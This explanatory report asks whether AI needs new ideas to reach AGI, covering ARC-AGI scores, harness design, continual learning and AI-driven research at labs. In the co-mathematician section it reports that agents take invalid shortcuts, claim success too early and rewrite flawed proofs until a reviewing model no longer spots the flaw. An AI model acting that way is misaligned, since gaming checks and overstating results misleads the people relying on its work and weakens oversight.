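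## Tests designed to reveal a missing ability

The best-known tests for an ability that current AI might lack are François Chollet's ARC-AGI puzzles. He designed them so that a system can't do well just from having seen many similar problems. In 2024 he and Mike Knoop, a software entrepreneur, set up the ARC Prize Foundation to run competitions on the puzzles. The foundation treated the low scores as evidence that scaling had stalled and that AGI needed new ideas. Critics of scaling rarely commit to a test in advance, so these scores are unusually useful for judging their claims.

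### Chollet's measure of intelligence

Chollet (2019), in *On the Measure of Intelligence*, argues that skill is a poor measure of intelligence because developers can buy it. With enough training data or built-in knowledge, they can make a system excellent at almost any single task. Nobody is born knowing chess, so a person who plays it well must have learned it with abilities that also work elsewhere, but a chess program needs no such abilities. This is why he defines intelligence as efficiency in acquiring new skills. With some subscripts left out, his formula is:

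I = Avg<sub>T</sub> [ ω<sub>T</sub> θ<sub>T</sub> Σ<sub>C</sub> p<sub>C</sub> · GD / (P + E) ]

T is a task, θ is the level of skill that counts as solving it, and ω is the value placed on solving it. C is a course of training that gets the system to that level, and p<sub>C</sub> is the probability of that course. The three quantities in the fraction are all measured against the shortest program that solves the task:

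- P (priors) is the share of that program that the system already contains at the start.
- E (experience) is the relevant new information that the system receives while learning.
- GD (generalization difficulty) is the share that someone would still have to write if they had the initial system and the shortest program that handles the training examples perfectly.

Suppose two systems learn the same task, each with a generalization difficulty (GD) of 0.6 and priors (P) of 0.1. The first needs experience (E) of 0.2, so its score, GD/(P + E), is 0.6/0.3, or 2. The second absorbs information slowly and needs much of it repeated, so its E is 1.1 and its score is 0.5. By this measure, the first system is four times as intelligent on this task. A system that contains the whole solution from the start has a GD of about zero, so it scores about zero however well it performs.

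As with AIXI, nobody can calculate these numbers exactly. Chollet doesn't claim that his definition is the only valid one. *On a measure of intelligence* (2024) questions whether efficient learning covers everything people mean by intelligence, but accepts that it is a sign of intelligence, which is all a test requires.

### One puzzle

Chollet's practical substitute for the formula is a set of puzzles that gives every test-taker the same few examples. Each puzzle shows about three coloured grids before and after some change. The test-taker has to work out the rule and draw the exact result for a new grid. Real puzzles have up to 30 by 30 squares and ten colours. Here is a much smaller one, modelled on a puzzle that the software developer Willison (2024) described, with B for blue and R for red:

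```
First example        Second example       Test
before   after       before   after       before   after
......   ......      ..RR..   ..BB..      ...B..     ?
.RR...   .BB...      B.RR.B   BBBBBB      RR....
BRR..B   BBBBBB      ......   ......      ..RRR.
......   ......      RR....   RR....      ...B..
```

The rule seems to be to join the blue squares with a line and turn only the red rectangles it hits blue. After the first example, a solver might think that everything red turns blue, but in the second example the rectangle that the line misses stays red.

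In the test grid, one blue square is above the other. A short program that fits both examples might look only for rows that begin and end in blue, and it would do nothing here. Most people see that a vertical line is still a line, and they draw this:

```
...B..
RR.B..
..BBB.
...B..
```

Going from rows to columns is a small instance of generalization difficulty, because the program that fits the examples has to change before it can solve the test.

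The puzzles don't use language or cultural symbols. The only prior knowledge they require is what Chollet, following a theory in developmental psychology, considers close to innate: an understanding that objects hold together and persist, an understanding that some things pursue goals, and a basic sense of number and geometry. Each puzzle has its own rule, so the answer to one doesn't help with the next.

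### The scores from 2019 to 2026

Chollet wrote in 2019 that no existing machine learning technique, including deep learning, seemed able to solve the first set of puzzles, now called ARC-AGI-1. He also expected that a system that solved them as well as people do could learn a wide range of human tasks from a handful of demonstrations, though he called his claims "highly speculative". The first claim held up for about five years. In a statement that Willison quotes, Chollet said that language models' scores had risen from 0% with GPT-3 in 2020 to 5% with GPT-4o in 2024.

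Specially built systems did better, and the best reached 55.5% in the 2024 competition. The foundation's report, *ARC Prize 2024* (2024), concluded that "New ideas are still needed to build AGI", because the test remained unbeaten despite five months of scrutiny and a $600,000 grand prize. That month, OpenAI's reasoning model o3 scored 75.7%, or 87.5% with 172 times as much computation. Chollet called this a "surprising and important step-function increase".

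ARC-AGI-2, released in March 2025, has puzzles in which several rules interact or apply in sequence. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026) reports that the winning entry in the 2025 competition scored 24%, while a commercial system that had Gemini 3 Pro repeatedly revise its own programs scored 54%. The newsletter writer Alberto reports in *OpenAI GPT-5.6* that by summer 2026, GPT-5.6 Sol, then the largest version of OpenAI's model, scored over 90% on both sets of puzzles.

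The third version changed the format to small computer games. The ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) describes 135 of them, 110 of which are private. The player sees a 64-by-64 grid and has a few keys and sometimes a pointer. Nobody explains the controls, the rules or even the goal, so the player has to work them out by experimenting.

ARC-AGI-3 scores are easy to misread. For each level, ARC Prize divides the number of moves a typical successful person needed by the number the system needed, then squares the result. A system that takes 100 moves where a person took 10 gets 1% for that level. Later levels count for more, so a system that matches people on the first three of five levels and then gets stuck scores 40%.

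| Version | What it was built to resist | How people did | Scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-1 (2019) | Memorised answers and patterns learned from huge amounts of data | At least one of three testers with high IQs solved each puzzle; about 30 seconds on average | GPT-4o 5% (2024); o3 75.7% (December 2024) |
| ARC-AGI-2 (March 2025) | Reasoning that copes with only one simple rule | Over 400 untrained people took part; about 300 seconds on average | Best commercial system 54% (2025); GPT-5.6 Sol over 90% (2026) |
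| ARC-AGI-3 (March 2026) | Systems that need instructions, or that try moves blindly | At least two of ten people finished each game; 8 minutes in a typical successful attempt | Opus 4.6 0.50% (March 2026); GPT-5.6 Sol 7.8% (July); GPT-6 Astra 62.7% (September) |

The ARC-AGI-3 scores in the table come from ARC Prize's minimal setup for comparing companies' models, now called the Standard harness. Astra scored 99.9% with memory features that OpenAI designed for it. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that by December, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 led on the Standard harness with 81.2%.

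ARC Prize's claim that humans can solve 100% of the games means only that at least two of the ten people who tried each game finished it. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates from the game logs that the average tester would score 48% on the public games. Alberto says that people reliably score over 90%. OpenAI had a reason to prefer a low figure, but its estimate is more believable than Alberto's because so few people had to finish a game for it to qualify.

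The forecasts for ARC-AGI-3 were partly right. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) said success would require new capabilities, including exploration, planning, memory and the ability to work out a goal. In a forum thread under a comment by intenex, a reader quotes Chollet as saying in February 2026 that the test would last about a year, or less if the big laboratories targeted it. That was a good forecast, so high scores by themselves don't refute him. But ARC Prize wrongly expected AI systems to keep needing many more moves than people, even in the games they solved.

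### Engineering, invention or preparation

These scores could mean that engineering solved the tests. On the Standard harness, OpenAI's models went from 7.8% to 62.7% in about two months, and nobody has named a scientific discovery that explains the jump. The leading systems in the 2025 competition combined familiar parts to propose an answer, check it and try again. However, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* describes how Astra plays, not what OpenAI changed to produce it, so a new training method could be part of the explanation.

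Another reading is that reasoning training was itself the new idea critics had asked for. *ARC-AGI-3* takes this view. It calls reasoning at test time "the key innovation" and says that without it, even the base models of March 2026 did poorly on the 2019 puzzles. *ARC-AGI-2* (2025) likewise says that progress required more than scaling the older approach.

Results on ARC-AGI-1 support this second reading well. GPT-4o was trained with vastly more compute than GPT-3 but scored only five percentage points higher. Within the year, o3, which was trained in a new way, gained about 70 more. The foundation was right that scaling pretraining had stalled on these puzzles, but the idea it said was missing arrived the same month. The comparison is imperfect because o3 had also trained on ARC's public puzzles and used a great deal of computation on each answer. Still, the result is roughly what the invention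 claim predicts, and it favours invention over theory because OpenAI achieved it by combining known methods and making them work at scale.

Another possible explanation is that developers prepared their models for the tests, deliberately or not. They can have a model write millions of ARC-like puzzles, solve them, check the answers and train on the successful reasoning. The private puzzles are then not very new to the model. ARC Prize believes that something like this happened with the first two versions of ARC. In one test, Google's Gemini 3 received grids of numbers with no mention of ARC or colours, yet in its reasoning it referred to green for 3 and magenta for 6, which is ARC's colour code. This shows that the model knew the format, but not that it had learned the private answers.

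The foundation published only 25 of the ARC-AGI-3 games and deliberately made the private ones different. Developers can still invent games to train on, and outsiders can't see what they use. The first scores on ARC-AGI-4, due in early 2027, will help a little. If the same models again start near zero, either their earlier success came partly from preparation or the new test needs an ability they have never had, and it may be hard to tell which.

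Chollet's position has changed less than the scores have. In a 2025 talk, *Benchmarking Agentic Intelligence*, he said that large-scale pretraining "has plateaued on true generalization". The ARC-AGI-3 paper, which he co-wrote, acknowledges that reasoning models have some fluid intelligence, the ability to handle new problems, but says they show it only where they have enough knowledge of the subject and where training can check answers exactly. It says human reasoning, by contrast, is "*not* bound by domain knowledge". That is too strong, since a good lawyer can't find the fault in a circuit without learning some electronics. But it is plausible that people need less knowledge than models do before they can start reasoning about something.

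Semafor's *AI research foundation releases test that will warn when AGI arrives* reports that Chollet said at launch that any rapid rise in ARC-AGI-3 scores would be real progress towards AGI. In line with this, ARC Prize calls Astra's result "meaningful progress towards generalization" but doesn't claim that Astra is AGI. The games are much simpler than the real world because they are small, the same move always has the same effect, and each game has a fixed goal. ARC-AGI-4 is meant to test whether systems can create new ideas.

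Another limit is that ARC Prize builds each version of the series from tasks that current systems can't do, so passing one can't show that nothing is missing. Failing one doesn't show that a system is generally weak, either. OpenAI says GPT-5.6 Sol had solved the cycle double cover conjecture, a longstanding problem in mathematics, at a time when it scored 7.8% on these games.

### Sample efficiency

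Critics' most common complaint is that AI needs far more experience than people to learn the same thing. ARC-AGI-3 allows a direct comparison by counting a player's moves in an unfamiliar game. ARC Prize tested about 500 members of the public and used the median number of moves among those who completed each level as the baseline. With OpenAI's memory features on, Astra needed fewer moves than the baseline on 96% of levels, and 51.7% fewer per level on average.

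This is strong evidence that a language model can learn a small new game from very little experience of that game. But a count of moves leaves out the thinking between moves and everything the model learned in training. In Chollet's formula, it measures part of E and none of P. Chollet wrote in 2019 that nobody should use such a test on AI systems with more extensive priors than it assumes. By that rule, a model trained on much of the internet shouldn't take the test. Astra was also less cost-efficient than the testers. It cost about $315 a game on the private set, while each tester cost about $13, plus $5 for a win.

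Small models give some idea of what is possible without all that prior training. Cognizant's *Small AI Model Reaches 76% on ARC-AGI 1* (2026) reports training a 75-million-parameter transformer from scratch on ARC puzzles and altered copies of them. Training and testing took a little over four hours on one chip, and the model solved about 76% of a public set of ARC-AGI-1 puzzles. Vakde's *44% on ARC-AGI-1 in 67 cents* describes a similar experiment that cost less than a dollar, and says only about a thousand puzzles are available. So the transformer doesn't always need enormous amounts of data. But Cognizant's engineers built the layout of the grids into their model, which replaces some of the missing experience with human design, and the model solved only about 17% of ARC-AGI-2.

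The usual everyday example is learning to drive. Transformer's *Scaling works. These researchers are betting billions it isn't enough* says its writer needed 50 supervised hours to qualify for a licence in Florida. Waymo's driverless cars have covered more than 200 million miles, plus billions in simulation. At 30 miles an hour, 50 hours is 1,500 miles, so Waymo's cars have driven over 130,000 times as far on real roads.

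That comparison is unfair because it leaves out what the teenager learned before driving. A 16-year-old has spent roughly 85,000 waking hours learning to see, steer their own body, and guess what other people are about to do, often from the passenger seat. If all of that counts as preparation for driving, Waymo's 6.7 million hours on the road are about 80 times as much, and many of Waymo's hours came after the cars were good enough to carry passengers. But counting simulated miles would raise the ratio, and most of the teenager's hours had nothing to do with traffic. There probably is a large gap, but nobody can say how large without deciding which earlier experience counts. Evolution makes this harder, since it gave the teenager a brain suited to moving through the world before any learning began.

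### Continual learning

A person who learns a game on Monday is usually better at it on Friday. A language model's parameters, however, stay fixed after training, so anything it works out during a task disappears afterwards unless software stores it as text.

In July 2026, OpenAI tested GPT-5.6 Sol on the 25 public ARC-AGI-3 games in two setups. In the official setup, the model lost its private reasoning after every move, and the oldest moves were dropped once the record grew too long. It scored 13.3%. In the other setup, the model kept its reasoning and summarised old material instead of losing it. It scored 38.3% and wrote about a sixth as much text. The model's parameters were the same in both runs, so better record-keeping alone nearly tripled the score.

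This is learning within one game, and calling it continual learning would be a stretch. The experiment didn't test whether the model could apply what it had learned to a different game a week later, or whether its notes would still be useful after thousands of games. Notes are also better suited to recording facts, such as that a red square opens a door, than to teaching skills that require practice, such as playing the violin.

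ARC-AGI-3 didn't test lasting learning in people either. Each tester got one attempt at each game, in a 90-minute session. Testers played about nine games each, so they could get used to this kind of puzzle, whereas the notes in ARC Prize's Standard harness last for only one game. A fairer test would give people and AI systems a series of related games over several weeks and let both keep notes. It would then check whether they learned the later games faster and how much they remembered of the early ones, since people would forget some of what they learned too.

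### Robustness to altered problems

Someone who understands a problem should still be able to solve it after a change that doesn't matter. In 2024 Iman Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple checked whether AI models could do this. They changed the names and numbers in problems from a well-known school arithmetic test, and in one version added a remark that sounds relevant but isn't. In one problem, a boy picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, but five of Sunday's kiwis are smaller than average. The answer is 190, but some models subtracted the five small ones and answered 185. Adding such remarks reduced models' accuracy by up to 65%. The leading models of 2026 are far better at mathematics, so these results are weak evidence about them.

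ARC Prize found a more recent case of brittleness before ARC-AGI-3 came out. It hired researchers to write software to help language models play, let the researchers work with three of the games, and then tested the software on the rest of the public set. With a program from Duke University, Claude Opus 4.6 went from 0% to 97.1% on a version of one game, but on another game it scored 0% with or without the program. ARC Prize concluded that the model could play such games when people gave it a suitable strategy, but that the strategy didn't carry over to games that needed a different one.

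That pattern may already be out of date. With OpenAI's memory features, Astra scored nearly 100% on private games that are all meant to differ from one another, so it can't have been relying on a strategy that suits only a few of them. But coping with a small change to a familiar problem is a different ability. An easy test would be to swap ARC's colour code around, which wouldn't make the puzzles any harder for a person, and see whether scores fall.

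In many other cases, though, irrelevant changes do affect people. In the 1960s the psychologist Peter Wason devised a puzzle in which people decide which cards to turn over to check a rule, such as "if there is a vowel on one side, there is an even number on the other". About nine in ten get it wrong, but most get it right when the rule is that anyone drinking beer must be over a certain age, although the logic is the same. Some schoolchildren would surely also have subtracted the five small kiwis, but Mirzadeh and colleagues didn't give their altered problems to people, so their results don't show how much worse the models did than people would have.

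## How much depends on the system built around a model

Better record-keeping alone nearly tripled GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public ARC-AGI-3 games, so some apparent gaps in a model's ability may come from faults in the software around it. People who think AGI is a design problem go much further and expect general ability to come from combining models with memory, tools, search and checking, all of which already exist.

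Ben Goertzel, an AI researcher who helped popularise the term AGI, held a version of this view long before large language models existed. In his OpenCog project and its successor, Hyperon, several programs work on one shared store of knowledge. One draws conclusions from uncertain facts, another evolves small programs by trial and error, and a third selects which knowledge to focus on. Goertzel wants them to help each other when they get stuck. For example, if the reasoning program faces a million possible next steps, a program that finds patterns could identify which kinds of step have worked before. No such system has yet shown anything like a language model's range of abilities, but Goertzel still thinks putting more computing power into language models is the wrong path. Mindplex's *Could generative AI be on the right path to AGI?* (2025) reports his comparison with a music generator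 trained only on music up to 1900, which he says would not invent progressive jazz.

In *AGI Requires Systems Engineering, Not Just Model Scaling* (2025), the blogger Vinci Rufus writes that "AGI is an engineering problem, not a model training problem". He would keep language models but combine them with memory and with ordinary software that does the same thing every time. He argues that scaling brings diminishing returns, but this doesn't show that a combination of parts would get any further.

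The parts of the system may be too weak. *AGI is not coming* (Torrielli, 2025) questions the assumption that the language model is already powerful enough and only needs the right system around it. *AGI Systems*, a chapter of the textbook MLSysBook that treats AGI as a matter of integrating systems, lists causal reasoning and transfer between fields among current limitations, and it isn't obvious which known part would supply either. The best way to find out how much the surrounding system matters is to put the same model in different systems.

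### A harness at work on one long task

A language model by itself only takes in text and returns text. The harness sends it a task and a list of tools. If the model replies with a request to run code, for example, the harness runs it and sends back the result along with the record so far. This cycle may repeat hundreds of times. The harness also has to choose what to keep, because a model can take in only a limited amount of text at once. If the limit is 200,000 tokens, twenty academic papers of 10,000 tokens each fill it.

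Zheng, von Glehn and colleagues (2026), in *AI co-mathematician*, describe a more elaborate harness that Google DeepMind built for mathematical research. They illustrate it with a variant of the moving sofa problem, which asks for the largest flat shape that can get round a right-angled corner in a corridor. In the variant, the shape has to get round both left-hand and right-hand corners, and the user wants to prove an upper limit on its area. The work goes roughly like this:

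1. The user uploads a paper. A coordinating agent, which is a language model with instructions for that role, asks what sort of result the user wants, writes down the goals and waits for approval.
2. The coordinator gives each goal to another agent. One of them searches the literature for earlier methods and looks up the exact wording of the theorems.
3. Another agent gets a reasoning model to prove that a certain computer search would give a valid limit. It then has a coding agent write the program.
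4. The coding agent can't mark the program as finished until its tests pass and a reviewing agent accepts them.
5. Suppose the search turns out to be too slow. The reviewer keeps rejecting the program, the harness saves the failed attempt, and the coordinator asks the user for a way to rule out more shapes early on.
6. With the user's suggestion, the agents improve the search and run it on many machines at once. Several reviewing agents then check the written report, and all of them have to approve it.

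Google's standard Gemini models play all these roles without special training. The designers supplied the division of labour, the shared files, the tools, and rules that no agent can skip. They added the rules because agents working on hard problems often take invalid shortcuts and claim success too early.

The reviewers are language models too, which limits how much they help. An agent that can't repair a flawed argument sometimes rewrites it until the reviewer no longer detects the flaw. In other cases the agent and the reviewer never agree, and the reasoning gets worse with each round.

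People can catch some of what the agents miss. The mathematician Marc Lackenby gave the system an open problem about finite groups and got back a proof that a reviewing agent had marked as wrong. He saw that the strategy was clever and knew how to fill the gap, and the system then wrote a complete proof. This is a good result for a research tool, but it is weaker evidence about AGI, because a human expert supplied the missing step. Zheng and colleagues say that when something unplanned goes wrong, models' judgment about what to do next is "far behind human capabilities".

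### The AI co-mathematician against Gemini

Epoch AI had the system attempt Tier 4, the hardest level of the FrontierMath problems, without human help. The system solved 23 of 48 problems (48%), a record in May 2026 that newer models have since beaten. Gemini 3.1 Pro, the model the system is built on, had scored 19%.

Zheng and colleagues credit the parallel lines of work, the reviews and the tools, but too many things changed at once to be sure. Gemini had taken the test in Epoch AI's own harness, with a tool for running Python programs and a fixed limit on tokens. The co-mathematician had different tools, no token limit and up to 48 hours for each problem, and could also use Deep Think, a Google system that reasons for longer. Zheng and colleagues don't report a like-for-like test, which would give Gemini the same time, tools and access to Deep Think without the coordinators and reviewers.

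Their examples do suggest that tools account for part of the gain. On a tiling problem in an internal test, the co-mathematician turned the core of the question into a large true-or-false logic puzzle and gave it to a standard solving program. Gemini on its own tried to find the answer by pure theory, which was much harder. The design view recommends combining a model with an existing solver in this way.

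### GPT-6 Astra with and without its earlier reasoning

ARC Prize changed much less when it compared two setups for GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3, its set of unfamiliar computer games. Both setups used the same model and the same private games. In the Standard harness, Astra kept only the notes it wrote, and its private reasoning was discarded after each move. The Provider Adapter harness kept that reasoning in a hidden form. It also used compaction, which replaces older material with a summary when the record gets too long.

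Astra also got its two famous scores at different settings for reasoning effort, 62.7% at "max" and 99.9% at "high". The table compares scores at the same setting and adds OpenAI's July test of the earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol.

| Model, games and reasoning effort | Minimal harness | Reasoning kept, with compaction |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, public games, max | 13.3% | 38.3% |
| GPT-6 Astra, private games, max | 62.7% | 98.6% |
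| GPT-6 Astra, private games, low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| GPT-6 Astra, private games, none | 35.2% | 96.7% |

TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that Astra did better with the adapter and no reasoning than with the Standard harness and maximum reasoning. Extra computation can't explain this, since the adapter run at maximum effort cost about $17,300, compared with about $26,100 for the Standard run. On games Astra solved in both harnesses, it used about half as many tokens with the adapter.

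TNW's headline is only partly right, though. Sol had the same kind of memory features in July and still scored only 38.3%, on public games that seem to be easier for it than the private ones. Astra, the newer model, scored far higher without those features, but needed them to get close to 100%. Many news stories, including TNW's own, compared Astra's 99.9% with the 7.8% that Sol scored in the Standard harness, which credits Astra with the harness's contribution.

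Oddly, the table shows that Astra scored half as much in the Standard harness with a little private reasoning as with none. ARC Prize doesn't explain this. Perhaps a model that can't reason privately writes more of its reasoning in its notes, which the harness keeps.

The adapter probably helped more by removing an obstacle than by adding an ability. OpenAI trains its models with their earlier reasoning available, and found that without it Sol had to work out the game afresh at every move. ARC Prize replies that a future AGI should manage with the Standard harness by writing good notes. That is a reasonable requirement for AGI, but the people who set the human baseline kept their memories between moves. The adapter therefore allows a fairer comparison with people, though the Standard harness is fairer for comparing different companies' models.

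This is still good evidence for the design view, because keeping earlier reasoning and summarising old material are general features. OpenAI also uses them in its products, and they helped on private games that nobody had designed them for.

### Johan Land's twenty-nine attempts

Johan Land, an independent researcher, built a system for the ARC-AGI-2 grid puzzles out of three companies' models (*Modality-Driven Search with Holistic Trace Judging for ARC-AGI-2*, 2026). It makes up to 29 attempts at each puzzle. Eight work from the grids as text, ten work from a slightly distorted picture of them, and eleven write a program that turns the input grid into the output grid. If the first few attempts agree, the system stops early to save money. Otherwise, three copies of GPT-5.2 each read all the attempts, including the reasoning, and pick the two best answers. The system adds up their choices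 and submits two guesses, as the rules allow.

Land's system scored 72.9%, the best verified result when ARC Prize announced it in February 2026. GPT-5.2 alone, at its extra-high reasoning setting, scored 52.9%. But Land's system cost about twenty times as much, $38.99 a puzzle compared with $1.90, although failed calls to OpenAI's servers probably inflated his bill. Land also compares his system with Gemini 3 Pro "standalone" at 54.0%, but that score came from another company's software, which had Gemini revise its answers.

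His records for the public puzzles cover 167 test grids, and at least one attempt was right on 144 of them. The full system solved 128, whereas a simple vote among the attempts would have solved about 120, so the judges added about eight. Making many attempts probably accounts for most of the rest of the improvement. On one puzzle, twelve attempts gave one wrong answer, eight gave another, and only one was right. A judge found that the attempts differed mainly on what happens at the edge of the grid, and used its two guesses to cover both possibilities.

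Variety seems to have helped too. Seven of the ten picture attempts solved a puzzle that works like a magnifying glass, compared with one of the eight text attempts and none of the eleven programs. Only programs solved a different puzzle. But Land never tested 29 attempts of a single kind, because each full run cost about $2,400, so his results can't separate the effect of variety from the effect of making more attempts. He also ran the system only once on each set of puzzles.

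Land also tried telling the models to identify the objects first and then the change, or to write hints before solving. These instructions made the models worse at the hardest puzzles, and he dropped them. He thinks the models' effort went into following instructions and they all ended up with the same wrong idea. He kept search and selection, with very little of his own knowledge about how to solve the puzzles, which is the kind of general method Sutton recommends in "The Bitter Lesson".

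### Whether stronger models make the structure unnecessary

Many AI developers expect structures like Land's to become obsolete quickly. The software project Rotifer distinguishes on its blog between engineering that patches a model's weaknesses, which becomes unnecessary when the model improves, and engineering that any model would need, such as recovering from errors during a long task. Land expected stronger models to narrow his lead, and wrote that newer ones had already begun to do so at a fraction of the cost.

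He was right. By summer 2026, GPT-5.6 Sol had scored over 90% on the same kind of puzzles. In a smaller example from the ARC-AGI-3 competition, ARC Prize reports that one entrant had its best run with all the extra machinery switched off.

But the models that overtook Land also used extra computation when answering. A reasoning model such as Sol can try out ideas and reject them before it replies, which is a form of search and checking. With more of this computation, GPT-5.2's ARC-AGI-2 score rose from 43.3% at the high setting to 52.9% at extra-high. So stronger models made Land's arrangement of attempts and judges unnecessary, but they still needed search and checking, which they did within their own reasoning. This fits the view that AGI needs those parts, but not the view that human designers have to put them together.

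So far, however, there is no sign here that better models need less help with memory. Keeping the earlier reasoning, with compaction, raised Sol's score by 25 points and that of Astra, the stronger model, by 36. The two models played different sets of games, so the exact difference means little. Better models could still come to need less help, since the best score on the Standard harness had reached 81.2% by December.

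Models can also build some of the structure themselves. ARC Prize tried Astra in a third harness, called PRO-LONG, where it could write and run programs. In a maze game with guards, it wrote a program to find routes, then others to handle combat and predict the guards' patrols, and used a fourth to check its predictions against what happened. If models can do this in real work and not only in small games, human designers may need to provide little more than a computer and file storage.

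### Whether a harness can supply lasting learning

Land points out that his system carries nothing over from one puzzle to the next, whereas a person would get a feel for such puzzles after a while. The co-mathematician keeps a record of failed attempts, but the published tests don't show whether this makes it better at later projects.

Ben Thompson, who writes the technology newsletter Stratechery, defines AGI as AI that learns continuously. He rejects the argument that it arrived in early 2025 with Claude Code, a harness in which Anthropic's model writes notes to files and reads them later. His objection is that the model itself doesn't change. When he was choosing parts for a home server in August 2026, Claude's knowledge of memory prices stopped at January, and it kept telling him to wait because prices would surely fall soon.

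A harness could prevent that mistake by looking up the current price, and it could save a note for next time. Using the notes gets harder as they pile up, because the model can read only a small share at once and something has to find the right ones. Notes also do little for skills that take practice.

Engineers could instead have the harness collect a system's experience and regularly retrain the model on it. The system as a whole would then retain what it learned, provided that retraining didn't damage earlier skills. Preventing that damage is the unsolved part of continual learning. None of the scores above measure lasting learning. A better experiment would give copies of one model the same job for several months, some with only their notes and others with regular retraining. If the copies with only notes kept up, lasting memory would look like a design problem. If they stopped improving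 while the retrained copies kept improving, notes alone would not be enough.

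## Whether AI systems can do the remaining research

Lasting memory may need a method that nobody has invented, but an AI system might invent it. AI companies already use their models for a growing share of their own research. If a model found the missing method, AGI would have required an invention, or even a new scientific explanation. The companies would still have reached it by engineering, because they would only have had to build and run a system that makes discoveries.

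In their RAND report, Sarma and colleagues describe, but don't endorse, the contrary view that present systems may be unable to reach AGI or to "invent the architectures that would". On this view, giving AI a reliable world model, for example, might take the kind of creative leap that current systems can't reliably make, so people would have to make it first.

Research on AI involves choosing a question, forming hypotheses, writing code, running experiments and judging the results. The argument RAND describes is mainly about hypotheses and judgment, while the best-known figures are about writing code.

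### Code and experiments at Anthropic

In June 2026, Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reported that Claude had written over 80% of the lines of code that the company merged into its main codebase in May, up from the low single digits before February 2025. A typical engineer also merged eight times as much code per day as in 2024, though Anthropic says this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity.

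Some of the extra code is for work that nobody would otherwise have done. In April, Claude made more than 800 fixes that cut one class of errors by a factor of a thousand, and the engineer in charge thought a person would have needed four years. These fixes were useful maintenance rather than research. A LessWrong post by Thomas Kwa and its comments discuss what an eightfold rise in code implies. Suppose coding used to take half of everyone's time, and each piece of code needs a fixed amount of other work, such as deciding what to build. Then even instant coding could at most double output. So either people at Anthropic now do the other work faster too, or each piece of code gets less of it.

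Anthropic has better evidence about experiments. It gives each new model code that trains a small AI model and asks it to make the code do the same training as fast as possible. Claude Opus 4 made the code about 3 times faster in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times faster in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it 4 times faster. The speed-up depends on how inefficient the original code was, so it is weak evidence about real training runs, but the comparison with people is impressive. Claude had to form small hypotheses, test them and keep what worked, though the goal and the measure of success were fixed.

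Claude had more freedom in a project on whether a weak model can supervise a stronger one. Researchers train the strong model on the weak model's answers, which are often wrong, and measure how close it comes to the score it would have reached with correct answers. If the weak model scores 60 and correct answers would take the strong one to 80, a method that gets it to 70 recovers half the gap. Two researchers recovered about 23% of the gap in about a week. A group of Claude agents recovered 97%, using 800 hours of combined work and about $18,000 of compute.

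The agents designed every experiment themselves, so this is evidence that they can form useful hypotheses. But the two people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rule, and the agents worked perhaps ten times as many hours as they did. The result also didn't carry over cleanly to models of the size that Anthropic sells.

Anthropic has also tried to measure judgment. It found 129 moments at which one of its researchers, working with Claude, had taken a wrong turn. It showed models only the work up to that point and asked what they would do next. Another copy of Claude, which knew how the session had ended, then compared each answer with the researcher's choice. It judged Opus 4.5's answer better 51% of the time and Mythos Preview's 64%.

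These were moments when the person had chosen badly, so this comparison favors the models. On 127 other moments, when the person's choice was strong, the models won only about 20% of the time. If every decision fell into one of these two groups, Mythos Preview would beat people overall only if people chose badly more than two-thirds of the time. The improvement between models is more informative than either percentage, although Claude also judged the comparisons.

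### Research that Claude "leads"

In September, Anthropic published a broader measure in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*. It uses a scale from Epoch AI that runs from AL0, where AI plays no part, to AL5, where AI works with no human involvement. At AL4, according to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging*, Claude "leads" the work, meaning it can complete most of the task from a high-level prompt while a person supervises. By August, 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development was at AL4, up from less than 1% in February. More than 90% was at or above AL3, the level at which AI does large parts of the work under close direction.

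None of the work was at AL5, which would require Claude to find a problem, decide what to do about it, and test and deploy a solution by itself. In ordinary English, the person who writes the prompt and supervises would be leading the work.

Claude also produced the ratings. TecnoAndroid's *Anthropic apre i dati* reports that an agent based on Claude sorted about 15,000 tasks, and Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports that Anthropic acknowledges the risk in having AI assess AI's work. The agent relied on Slack messages and other internal records, which probably leave out some of the staff's thinking. Anthropic checked whether its staff had moved on to entirely new kinds of task since January, which would have made the share misleading, and found no increase in such tasks. But even an accurate share of the work wouldn't show who had the important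 ideas, since an important decision, such as dropping a bad approach, may take only an afternoon.

On 6 September, OpenAI made a similar claim in *Research acceleration* (2026), saying that by its own measurements it now had an "automated research intern". It defines this as a system that, under human direction, does well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still set the company's research priorities. Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026) reports that people had to intervene in over half of the successful agent tasks in the four-to-eight-hour range. That figure excludes failed tasks, so the system must have completed fewer than half of all such tasks unaided. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development* reports that OpenAI's next goal is to have, by March 2028,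 an AI researcher that can make progress on deep learning.

### Two results that human researchers rejected

Outside the companies, Kirgis and colleagues directly tested whether AI agents can do open-ended research in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026). They gave agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 research questions from unpublished papers written for NeurIPS, so the agents couldn't look up the answers. The agents had a $3,000 budget (Buntz, 2026, *AI agents with $3,000 budget flunk open-ended AI research assignment*). They did all the engineering, but the papers' original authors rejected both results. The outcome was similar when the team repeated one case with GPT-5.6 Sol.

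The study covered only two cases, and newer models have come out since. The authors may also have favoured their own way of answering the question. Still, experts outside the companies judged the finished research, which is not true of the companies' figures. The agents could build and run what they had planned, which suggests that the difficulty lay elsewhere.

| Evidence | Who chose the question | What the AI did | Who or what judged the result |
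|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's share of merged code | People | Wrote over 80% of the lines | Nobody measured research results |
| Anthropic's speed-up test | People | Tried out changes to existing code | A clock and correctness checks |
| Anthropic's supervision project | People | Hypotheses, code and experiments | A scoring rule written by people |
| Anthropic's next-step test | People | Suggested one next step | Claude, with hindsight |
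| Anthropic's automation index | Usually people, since AL5 was at zero | Most of the task, in 26% of the work | Claude sorted the tasks by level |
| OpenAI's research intern | People | Well-defined tasks, often with help | OpenAI |
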